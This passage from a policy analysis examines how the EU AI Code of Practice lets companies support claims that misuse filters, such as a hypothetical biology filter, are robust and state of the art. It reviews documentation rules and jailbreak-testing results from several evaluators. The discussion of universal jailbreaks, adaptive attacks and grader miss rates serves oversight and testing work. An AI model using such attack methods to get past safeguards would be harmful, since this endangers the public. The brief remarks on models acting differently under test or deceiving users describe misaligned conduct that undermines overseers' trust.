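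The exception for unchanged models is a poor fit for safeguards because it could apply even if attackers have spent those six months learning to defeat the filter. The general duty to update would still apply, but it depends on the company noticing that the filter has weakened. Measure 1.3 lists safeguards that have become less effective as a reason to reassess the Framework, but Measure 7.6 gives no such example for updating the Model Report.

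Every updated report needs a changelog explaining how and why the report has changed. An official could use the changelog to see, for example, that a company no longer describes its filter as robust.

### Delivery and the 15-day delay

Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, and to any update within five business days of approving it. The Code does not require the company to wait for a reply, so the report can arrive on launch day.

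The company may not redact the report unless national security laws that apply to it require this. The exception also covers non-European laws, and many of the best-known signatories are American. The exception could matter for the biology filter, because a serious test of whether a model helps with weapons may involve classified information. The company might then tell the AI Office that the filter works but black out parts of the evidence.

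A company can also delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must then provide an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification under Measure 7.2 and the information under Measure 7.5 on material changes in the risk landscape, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

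It does not have to contain anything under Measures 7.3 or 7.4. For up to three weeks after launch, the AI Office may therefore have the company's reasons for accepting the risk but not the full description of the safeguards, the test results or the outside reports. A detailed justification will probably mention the biology filter, but officials can't check that argument until the evidence arrives. The public is also likely to start trying to break the filter during those weeks.

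Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones that the Code calls small mid-caps, may provide less detail where their size and capacity make this necessary. The Code does not relax the standard for safeguards in the same way, so a small company's filter could be as important as a larger company's but much harder to assess from the documentation.

### The missing justification for "state of the art"

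If a signatory relies on a best practice, a state-of-the-art measure or something more innovative to show that it follows the Code, Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of its justification for choosing that measure. The signatory keeps this record and hands it over on request. The Model Report's list of required contents does not include the signatory's reasons for calling a safeguard state of the art.

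For the biology filter, the documents divide as follows.

| Part of the claim | Place in the Code | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter does | Measure 7.3, point 2 | With the Model Report |
| The filter's detailed design | Measure 10.1 | On request |
| Why it is robust enough | Measure 7.3, point 2 | With the Model Report |
| Relevant test results and samples | Measure 7.3, point 1 | With the Model Report; more samples on request |
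| Known weaknesses | Measure 7.3, point 2 | With the Model Report |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Measure 7.4 | With the Model Report, if available and not confidential |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | Measure 7.2 | With the Model Report, or in the interim report if there is a delay |
| Why the filter is state of the art | Measure 10.1 | On request |

Measure 10.1 requires the company to draw up a detailed description of its safety mitigations in advance and keep it up to date, but only to "keep track of" its justification for calling a mitigation state of the art. The material for that justification can be scattered across emails, meeting notes and test logs, and the company may compile it when the AI Office asks. The facts in the resulting document may be correct, but an official would find it hard to tell whether the company compared the mitigation with the alternatives before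 the launch or only after the request.

The Code requires companies to keep the descriptions for at least ten years after the model's release. It is unclear whether this period also applies to the justifications, which the Code covers in a later passage.

A careful company might include the justification in its Model Report anyway. It has to explain there why the filter is appropriate, and a comparison with other filters would help. But it could also meet that requirement without the comparison, by showing that the filter is suitable, necessary and robust.

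This arrangement has some merit. The Model Report has to address the most important question about the biology filter, which is whether it stops people from getting help with a weapon. A long comparison with competitors' filters could distract from that question, and the AI Office can request the comparison whenever it needs one.

The arrangement is harder to defend for the tests, which must be at least state of the art. The company must describe in the Model Report how it ran its evaluations, but its reasons for considering the methods state of the art can also stay in its files. If it tested the biology filter with last year's attacks, the results might look excellent. Only an official who knew the current techniques would realise that something was missing, and they would then have to request the justification. The AI Office could close much of this gap by routinely requesting these justifications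 when it receives a Model Report.

### What the public sees

Outsiders see far less than the AI Office does. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They remove anything that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories do not have to publish this summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

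Samwald and colleagues do not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the company decides first. One could argue that publication is nearly always necessary for the most capable models, because independent researchers find weaknesses that companies miss. A company could reply that the AI Office and its chosen evaluators provide enough scrutiny. Even in a generous summary of the biology filter, the company might disclose little more than that it filters dangerous biology questions and tests the filter regularly.

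California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has probably done at least as much as the Code to make Frameworks public. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires leading developers to publish a framework on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explained when it published its own. This requirement has no condition like the Code's "if necessary".

### OpenAI's public Framework

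OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the Framework that the company maintains under the Code, and also serves as the company's framework under the California law. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May 2026, more than ten months after the Code came out, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own approach.

Much of the document follows the Code closely. OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail, as Measure 7.2 requires. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. In some cases where it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a dangerous capability threshold, it has treated the model as having reached it.

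The passage on safety mitigations is much less detailed. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it will consider the model's release and distribution strategy, both in wording taken from Measure 5.1. It omits the measure's requirement that mitigations be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure. Elsewhere it says outside experts may stress-test the safeguards of models approaching a new risk tier. The public document's tables give examples of what a model could do at each risk tier but not the safeguards each tier would require. The Code requires the full Framework to describe these safeguards at a high level, so the AI Office may have information that the public lacks.

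OpenAI is more specific about security. It lists encryption of unreleased weights, approval by more than one person, limits on the rate of access, and outside audits. A reader can at least ask whether these controls exist, but it's much harder to know what to ask about "appropriate" safety mitigations.

Two other passages seem to fall short of the Code. Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers for all four specified risks, but OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release may work better against this risk than testing a model beforehand. That may well be right, but the Code allows criteria other than tiers only for risks outside the four. OpenAI also narrows the six-monthly update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed, whereas the Code's exception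 requires that capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed at all. A model that became more willing to deceive its users without becoming more capable would need a six-monthly update under the Code, but not necessarily under OpenAI's wording. (OpenAI does promise a separate update if it has reason to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined.)

OpenAI commits to keeping the framework state of the art. Its legal department oversees updates to the framework and works with other teams to decide which are needed to meet this commitment. The public document does not explain how they would compare the framework with other companies' frameworks or with outside research.

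OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, supports the company's case mainly by describing what it does. OpenAI tests models before release, publishes system cards (documents on a model's abilities, risks and test results), brings in outside experts and gives vetted cybersecurity professionals special access to its models. These practices are reasonable, but describing them does not show that a particular safeguard works.

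### Anthropic's documents and its release pause

Anthropic has spread its account over more documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025 and covers the California law "and other regulatory requirements". The announcement that month listed cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage; and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page on its safety practices, also listed harmful manipulation, so the list covered all four risks specified in the Code.

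Anthropic also has a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version has sections on Risk Reports, their redaction and their external review. According to the Anthropic hub, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering how harm might occur, which mitigations are active, how high the overall risk is, and whether to continue development and deployment. This is close to what the Code requires in a Model Report, and Risk Reports are probably the closest public equivalent. But Anthropic writes them under its own policy, and outsiders can't tell how closely they match what it sends to the AI Office.

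Anthropic comments on particular safeguards more directly than OpenAI does in its framework. It offers some of its strongest models in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards so that Anthropic can release it generally. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said those safeguards were robust enough for general release but would sometimes block harmless requests. For the next version, Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. It reported that the Fable 5.1 safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but triggered more often than those on another of its models, Opus 5. It also reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

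These statements are more informative because they could be shown to be wrong. If someone demonstrated a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, readers would know that Anthropic had missed something. Still, how much "we have not found evidence" means depends on how hard the company looked and what it counts as critical. A failure rate under a described attack would be stronger public support for a safeguard claim.

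On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Signatories rarely cite their filters publicly as a reason not to release a model. The pause is consistent with Measure 4.2, which makes release conditional on acceptable risk.

The filters on Anthropic's existing models may still be adequate despite the pause, because a filter that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable successor. But an official reading the announcement would want to know whether the problem also affects models already on the market. If the problem materially undermines Anthropic's reasons for accepting those models' risks, Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report. Amodei's decision also shows that outsiders may be unable to judge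 whether a company's costly decision about a safeguard was necessary or should have come sooner.

### What outsiders cannot judge

As of early December 2026, no signatory appears to have published a full Model Report. System cards and Risk Reports contain some of the same information, and for certain models they may contain most of it, but outsiders can't compare them with the reports the AI Office received. They can't see whether a company told the AI Office about a weakness that it left out of its system card, or whether the conditions under which its reasoning would fail are specific enough to be useful. They also can't use the reports' required entries to compare two companies' filters.

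This also makes it hard to judge the AI Office. If the office accepts a poor justification for the biology filter, people outside the company and the Commission may not find out until the filter fails.

The Code does give some outsiders another way to check safeguards. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations. Signatories select the evaluators using published criteria. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could use this access to attack the biology filter and publish the result without seeing the Model Report. That might be more informative than a public summary, if signatories choose evaluators who are willing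 to publish unfavorable findings.

### Studies of company practice

Researchers have compared companies' published documents with the Code, though some of the comparisons are already dated. Stelling and colleagues published the Oxford mapping of industry practice the day after the final Code came out, but they based it on the third draft. They searched safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure in the draft's safety and security section. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

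The mapping makes it harder for a signatory to argue that the Code's approach is unfamiliar or impractical. It doesn't show that any company carries out the measures, and it is not meant to indicate legal compliance. It is based on a draft with sixteen commitments, so anyone using it today has to match those to the ten in the chapter's final version.

A stricter assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. The criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score does not mean that a company has breached the Code. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues thought might be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism was that vague commitments make it hard to predict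 what a company will do, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or check whether it has kept its word.

The two results are compatible because a company can have a relevant sentence for almost every measure in the Code even if every sentence is too vague to check. "We implement appropriate mitigations" would count as a relevant passage in a mapping exercise, but an official would learn almost nothing from it about the biology filter.

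In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, took a third approach and set company frameworks beside the Code in a series of tables. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) covers safety and security mitigations, and *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) covers the thresholds for acceptable risk. The tables have columns for eight developers and list frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

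The tables use the final Code's numbering but paraphrase its text. Their paraphrase of Measure 5.1 leaves out robustness under adversarial pressure, which is the most demanding part of the measure. Some of the company documents are also out of date. Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) and xAI's (August 2025) came out after the final Code, but the Anthropic and OpenAI documents came out before it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published the compliance frameworks described above, so the tables are a poor guide to what those two companies now promise.

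All these studies examine what companies have written. Checking whether companies follow it is harder, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that external assessments of compliance with safety frameworks remain limited. It attributed this partly to the newness of most frameworks, the scarcity of public information, and the lack of standardised external audits. The AI Office can overcome the lack of public information about signatories because it receives their Model Reports, but it still has to work out how to audit these companies.

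A good Framework is also becoming easier to write. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a template Framework based on the final Code, replacing an earlier version based on the third draft, and released it into the public domain. It has sections on risk assessment, safety and security mitigations, the effectiveness of those mitigations, and the contents and updating of Model Reports. A small company without a policy team could adapt it in a few days. That is useful, but it also makes a complete and well-organised Framework weak evidence that the company has thought hard about its own models.

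## What evidence would support a safeguard claim

In the invented example, the company says that its biology filter withstands determined attacks, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and that the filter is state of the art. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. A filter can work as its designers intended and still leave too much risk if they set too low a standard. It can also keep the risk acceptable without being state of the art, because a competitor's filter is far better.

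### What each claim needs

Nobody can check whether a filter works as designed until the company states which questions it should block, which it should let through, and what kind of attacker it should stop. The company then needs results for harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, because a filter that blocked all biology would catch every dangerous biology question but also block the harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test with 542 prompts written by specialists, ranging from the highest-risk topics to ordinary biology. SecureBio records how many hazardous prompts a model refuses and how many benign ones it answers.

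To support a claim that the risk is acceptable, the company has to estimate how many people will try to get past the filter, how often they will succeed, and how much a successful attempt would help them. Estimating how much it would help requires a baseline, meaning what the same people could do with a search engine and some textbooks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) found that reports on red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, rarely include one. Without a baseline, a reader can't tell whether a leaked answer poses a serious danger or only repeats what is already in a library.

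The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model's compliance with a dangerous request may not indicate risk, because compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) offers a way to check this kind of safeguard claim. Before release, the testers set thresholds for how much a model may add to what people can already do. Some results met or approached those thresholds, most notably for radiological weapons. The developer then trained the model to address the problem and updated its content moderation, and a second round of tests found that the model no longer exceeded the same thresholds. The thresholds need to be set first because a company that picks them after seeing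 the results can always pass. Nobody carried out the attack plans, so how likely a good plan is to lead to actual harm remains an estimate.

Companies are often vague about what evidence would be enough. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's framework 50% on this point for its safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The company had listed only "potential" ways of assessing those safeguards, and the researchers advised it to describe what evidence would be sufficient.

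The claim to be at the forefront needs the comparison with alternatives described earlier, and all the safeguards have to face the same test.

### The Code's standards for testing

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), three fellows at RAND, had proposed the same qualities for evaluations in the EU when no standards for such tests existed. They also proposed portability, which the Code leaves out.

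Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible within the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest, among other things, large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and keeping the test questions out of the training data. If the biology filter had been trained on the 500 questions the company later used to test it, a perfect score would be very weak evidence that it works on other questions.

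External validity means that the results carry over outside the test. A company that tested only single questions in English would learn little about attackers who use other languages or spread a question over a long conversation. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test than they do with real users, which makes some results harder to interpret.

Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A company can show this by having an outside team repeat the test, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data and code. This is harder when the company keeps changing the product. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, while most other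 models' results stayed flat. A test result therefore needs a date and an exact model version so that readers know what was tested.

Appendix 3.3 requires broader and deeper tests of a safeguard the more the company's case for accepting the risk depends on it. The testing techniques must be at least state of the art. Most of the case depends on the biology filter, so a quick check of it is not enough. The company has to consider whether the filter works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled it, and how likely it is to become less effective. Estimating that likelihood requires a forecast, and results from launch week are weak evidence for one.

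Under Appendix 3.4, the testing team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues count a relevant PhD, a widely used evaluation method or three years of relevant work as signs of this expertise. To test a filter on biological questions, for example, a team may need hackers to get past it and biologists to recognise which answers matter. The team also needs computing power, engineers who can find bugs, and suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a company that gave its testers only one week should have to explain why that was enough.

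Appendix 3.5 also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them for a similarly safe or safer model, or if it started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must treat the missing outside test as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

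An independent evaluator does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The Code does not specify how much paid work creates financial dependence, which is a problem because the field has few qualified testers and few customers. The Code also prohibits the company from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and the model's outputs from the tests without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise the company could block the specific attacks the evaluators tried, making the filter look stronger than it was.

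After release, Measure 3.5 gives outside evaluators the free model access described earlier, including access to the models' written reasoning where it is available. The same exception applies to similarly safe models. Access to the version with the fewest safeguards is especially useful because an evaluator can run the same attacks with and without the biology filter and see how much the filter contributes.

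### What 3,000 failed attacks show

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get dangerous biology past the filter, and every attempt fails. If the filter's true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that comes to about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts.)

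Even with a failure rate no higher than the upper limit of 0.1%, 100,000 real attempts could yield 100 failures. The true number may be much lower, perhaps zero, but this test can't show whether it is. To lower the limit to ten failures, the company would need 30,000 test attempts without a failure, and to lower it to one, it would need 300,000. Whether 100 failures are tolerable depends on how much each one helps the person who gets the answer, which the test doesn't measure.

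The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. With thousands of answers to grade, they will usually rely on another AI model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked its automated graders against human reviewers. The graders rarely raised a false alarm, but they missed about 24% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. At the biology miss rate, 3,000 attempts with no detected failure provide only as much evidence as about 2,000 would with perfect grading, and the limit rises to roughly 0.15%.

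A more serious problem arises if the attempts are not independent. The testers might have written 30 attack templates and tried each with 100 different questions. If each template works on either every question or none, the company really has only 30 observations, and the limit is nearly 10%. An official who sees "3,000 attempts" in a Model Report should ask how many different attack ideas the testers tried.

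### Attackers who adapt

Even a flawless test of this kind measures only how the safeguard handles attempts like the ones the testers made. Real attackers look for whatever the testers overlooked, and they keep trying. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 attempts, unless the company notices and closes the account.

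A filter's average failure rate in testing can be misleading because an attacker who finds a method that works will use it again and may share it. Testers call a method a universal jailbreak if it works on most or all of the dangerous requests in a field. Once such a method is circulating, the failure rate among people who know it could rise from 0.1% to nearly 100%, even though the filter hasn't changed. The test average may still be accurate for curious or careless users, but they are not the main concern.

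OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of test. One used a fixed set of hostile prompts. In the other, automated attackers read the model's answers and changed their approach over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts, which is much closer to how a persistent attacker would judge it. These attackers had not been used to train the model. Both tests covered the model without the classifiers that OpenAI adds in its products, so they measured only one layer of protection.

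Events can quickly undermine a company's confidence in its safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards it considered robust enough for general release. On 12 June the US government acted to restrict the model because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after the problem had been addressed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

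### How long experts need

Because attackers who keep trying are more likely to succeed, some testers measure how much effort a skilled attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute had its experts look for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak the earlier system, but the later one took them more than seven hours and required them to develop a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well.

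These results support a claim of progress much better than a claim of robustness. The later system took about 40 times as much effort, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. But the experts needed only seven hours, and a group that wants a biological weapon can presumably spare more than that. The institute also found weaknesses in every system it tested. The comparison covers only two systems, and a different team might have been faster or slower.

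Protection also varies a great deal within a single product. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A general statement that "our safeguards are robust" is therefore nearly useless, and the company should specify the kind of misuse and the form of access. The company also can't argue that a more capable model will protect itself, because the institute found almost no correlation between capability and robustness, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

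Longer cooperation with testers gives a company better evidence than a single test before launch. The UK AI Security Institute began working on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, and the work covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI described it as continuing rather than tied to one release. The institute reported that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. A company that can list such weaknesses and show that it fixed them has a stronger case than one whose testers found nothing in a week.

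A provider still has to show that its fixes work. When the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had flagged, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final result because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. The test therefore doesn't establish whether the released safeguards work, only that an earlier version failed.

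Tests like these also require access to the models. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that the British institute might not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The AI Office has legal powers to evaluate models itself, but a signatory that relies on the institute for outside evidence may need another source.

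### Comparing safeguards on a common test

Companies mostly compare their models with their own earlier ones. On its set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how Astra compares with competitors' models. Even comparisons with earlier models need care. OpenAI warns in its system card that scores from older cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and data change. The card's fixed prompts also came from attackers tasked with breaking earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them.

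In July 2026, Timm and colleagues, who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ran the same attacks on four companies' models. They used 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer put together. They screened these on small sets of dangerous requests, then tested the combinations that passed on a full set of 360 requests covering biological, chemical, explosive, radiological and nuclear, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of those fields.

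| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These results count strongly against the two weaker models. Timm and colleagues used widely accessible techniques that other developers already defend against. A company could hardly call its safeguard state of the art if it fails this test.

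The zeros prove less, and FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), stresses that they are not a certificate of safety. For the biology filter, finding no successes in 1,000 random combinations puts the share that would work below about 0.3%. But the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model as they go. They found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 either, which the British experts had broken in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain part of that difference, and the experts' freedom to adapt may too.

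An overall ranking can also mislead anyone interested in a single risk. Grok 4.5 ranked worst overall, yet the expert combinations that produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for its predecessor, Grok 4.3, produced none for Grok 4.5. A company with a poor record on cyber misuse may have a respectable biology filter, or the reverse.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has wider coverage, comparing 54 models on biological misuse. It keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and it reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 47% chance of succeeding at least once, so officials should not treat a low single-attempt figure as evidence of protection against a patient attacker.

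All these tests compare whole products. They can show that a company's biology protections are among the best, but the reason may be the model's refusal training rather than the filter. To show that the filter itself is at the forefront, the company would have to compare it with rival filters on the same model, using the same attacks on each. If the AI Office adopts the verifiability criterion in the Oxford memo, the company would also have to let outsiders examine the result. No company appears to have published such a comparison for a leading model.

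### The objection that nobody agrees on a measure

A company might object that this evidence is impossible to provide because there is no agreed measure of a safeguard's strength. The objection has some merit. Testers use different units, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the whole field of evaluation "methodologically immature" and its assessments frequently opaque.

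| Measure | Used by | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | UK AI Security Institute | Whether another team would be faster |
| Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Timm and colleagues | Attacks that adapt to the model |
| Chance of a break in one attempt | Gray Swan | What happens when attackers keep trying |
| Share of hostile requests refused | OpenAI | How competitors would do on the same requests |

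Whether a safeguard appears to work can depend on how it is measured. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's cyber tests, but Timm and colleagues could not find a universal jailbreak for it. Both results may well be right, because OpenAI seems to have tested the model without its surrounding filters, whereas Timm and colleagues counted only attacks that worked across most of a field.

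The choice of measure can also change how companies rank. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks and ran 18 models on them. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, xAI scored slightly better than Google, although Timm and colleagues found far more universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok than in Google's Gemini. Scores also fell by 14 to 37 points when Emmerson and colleagues counted each model's worst answer to a question instead of its average. A company can therefore look for the measure that favors its filter.

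The company can support two of the three claims, that the biology filter works and that the remaining risk is acceptable, without a common measure. It can describe the attackers it has in mind, choose a test and a passing score in advance, and report the results. It can use hours, dollars or percentages, as long as they fit the scenario. The AI Office can then debate whether the scenario is realistic, which is more useful than debating units.

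Disagreement between measures also matters less for weak safeguards than for strong ones. A filter that an expert defeats in 10 minutes with a public method is inadequate by any measure. The rankings also broadly agree, with Emmerson et al. and Timm et al. both placing Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of xAI and Google overall. Timm et al. found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the order of the models.

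The objection is much stronger against claims to be state of the art, at least when comparing the strongest safeguards. Timm and colleagues broke neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol, so their test can't show which had the better safeguards. A company in that position can honestly say that its safeguard was among the best on a named test on a given date, but if it says it has the best safeguard, it is probably claiming more than anyone can now demonstrate.

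An agreed test would help, but developers would train their models to pass it, so it would soon stop being useful without maintenance. Emmerson and colleagues tried to address this by rewording the benchmark questions and placing them in new scenarios. In a blind check, 83% of the sampled changes preserved the original harm, and the other 17% presumably tested something else. Private questions stay useful longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever wrote them. Several imperfect tests, at least one chosen by someone other than the company, would be harder to game than a single official score.

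## How the AI Office can check a claim: dialogue, documents and model tests

The company in the biology example chooses its own tests and reports its own results, so the AI Office needs ways to check both. It can talk to the company, demand documents and, if necessary, test the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure in detail, it can do any of this without first opening formal proceedings.

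### Technical compliance dialogues

In a technical compliance dialogue, AI Office staff informally ask a provider how it assesses and reduces risk, and the provider explains its practices or improves them. The AI Office calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission's published answer to providers' questions. The AI Office has held them since 2025 and intended to continue or even intensify them after August 2026. If a dialogue isn't enough, the AI Office may use its formal powers.

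The Act allows the AI Office to start a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting information or access to a model. Before an access request, the dialogue may cover the company's internal testing and safeguards, among other things. The AI Office can therefore ask about the biology filter in conversation even when it is already considering a test.

Little is public about how the dialogues have gone. Mätzler, who saw them from the providers' side, found the AI Office very cooperative until August 2026. Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026) that, in March 2026, an AI Office official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, such as the summary of training data that every provider has to publish. That summary has little to do with safeguards, so the remark doesn't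 prove that companies were equally reticent about their filters. Still, a company that is slow to publish something the law requires is unlikely to volunteer its filter's failure rate.

At that time the AI Office could not compel anyone to answer. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in June 2026 that information requests and, where necessary, model access "will become mandatory" from August, according to Agence Europe. A company that answers evasively in a dialogue today must expect the same question in a formal letter, so the informal talks are probably more productive than they were in the first year.

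Conversation is useful for checking a state-of-the-art claim mainly because officials can ask follow-up questions. If a company says its biology filter is state of the art, they can ask which other filters it tried, when, and against which attacks. An engineer who ran that comparison can answer in a minute. Officials also talk to several leading companies, so they may notice that one has never considered an attack that the others defend against. The Act's confidentiality rules prevent them from passing on a competitor's method, but they can still ask about the attack.

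A dialogue can't show that the company's answers are true. The company decides which staff to bring and what to show, and a polished presentation may make a weak filter more convincing than a strong one that is presented honestly. The talks can also go on for months while the model stays on the market.

### What a formal request can reach

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

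For a signatory, this covers the records that Measure 10.1 of the Code requires, including the filter's detailed design and the reasons for calling it state of the art. It probably also covers much that the Code doesn't mention, such as raw test logs or a list of every jailbreak the company's staff found.

A company might object that the AI Office doesn't need its comparison with rival filters to assess compliance, because neither the Act nor the Code expressly requires a state-of-the-art safeguard. The objection is weak if the company itself called its filter state of the art to show that it follows the Code. It fails for the tests of the filter, because those tests must be state of the art.

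How much the AI Office learns depends heavily on how it words its request. If it asks the company to "describe the robustness of the biology filter", the company will probably restate its Model Report. The AI Office would learn more by asking for every method that got past the filter since 1 June, how long each one took the testers to find, and when the company fixed it. It could also ask for the original files behind the state-of-the-art justification, because their dates would help show when the company made the comparison.

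Lawyers will shape the answers. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises companies to set up procedures for such requests, including clear internal responsibility, legal review and accuracy checks. The replies should therefore be more reliable than remarks in a meeting, but they may also be more guarded, because a careful lawyer answers only the question asked.

The AI Office can't search for the files itself, because its new power to inspect premises doesn't cover its supervision of models. So it relies on the company to search its own records honestly. An official who doesn't know about a test is unlikely to notice that its results are missing.

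A formal request matters more for companies that haven't signed the Code, because the reply may give the AI Office its first detailed account of their safeguards.

### The first requests, in August 2026

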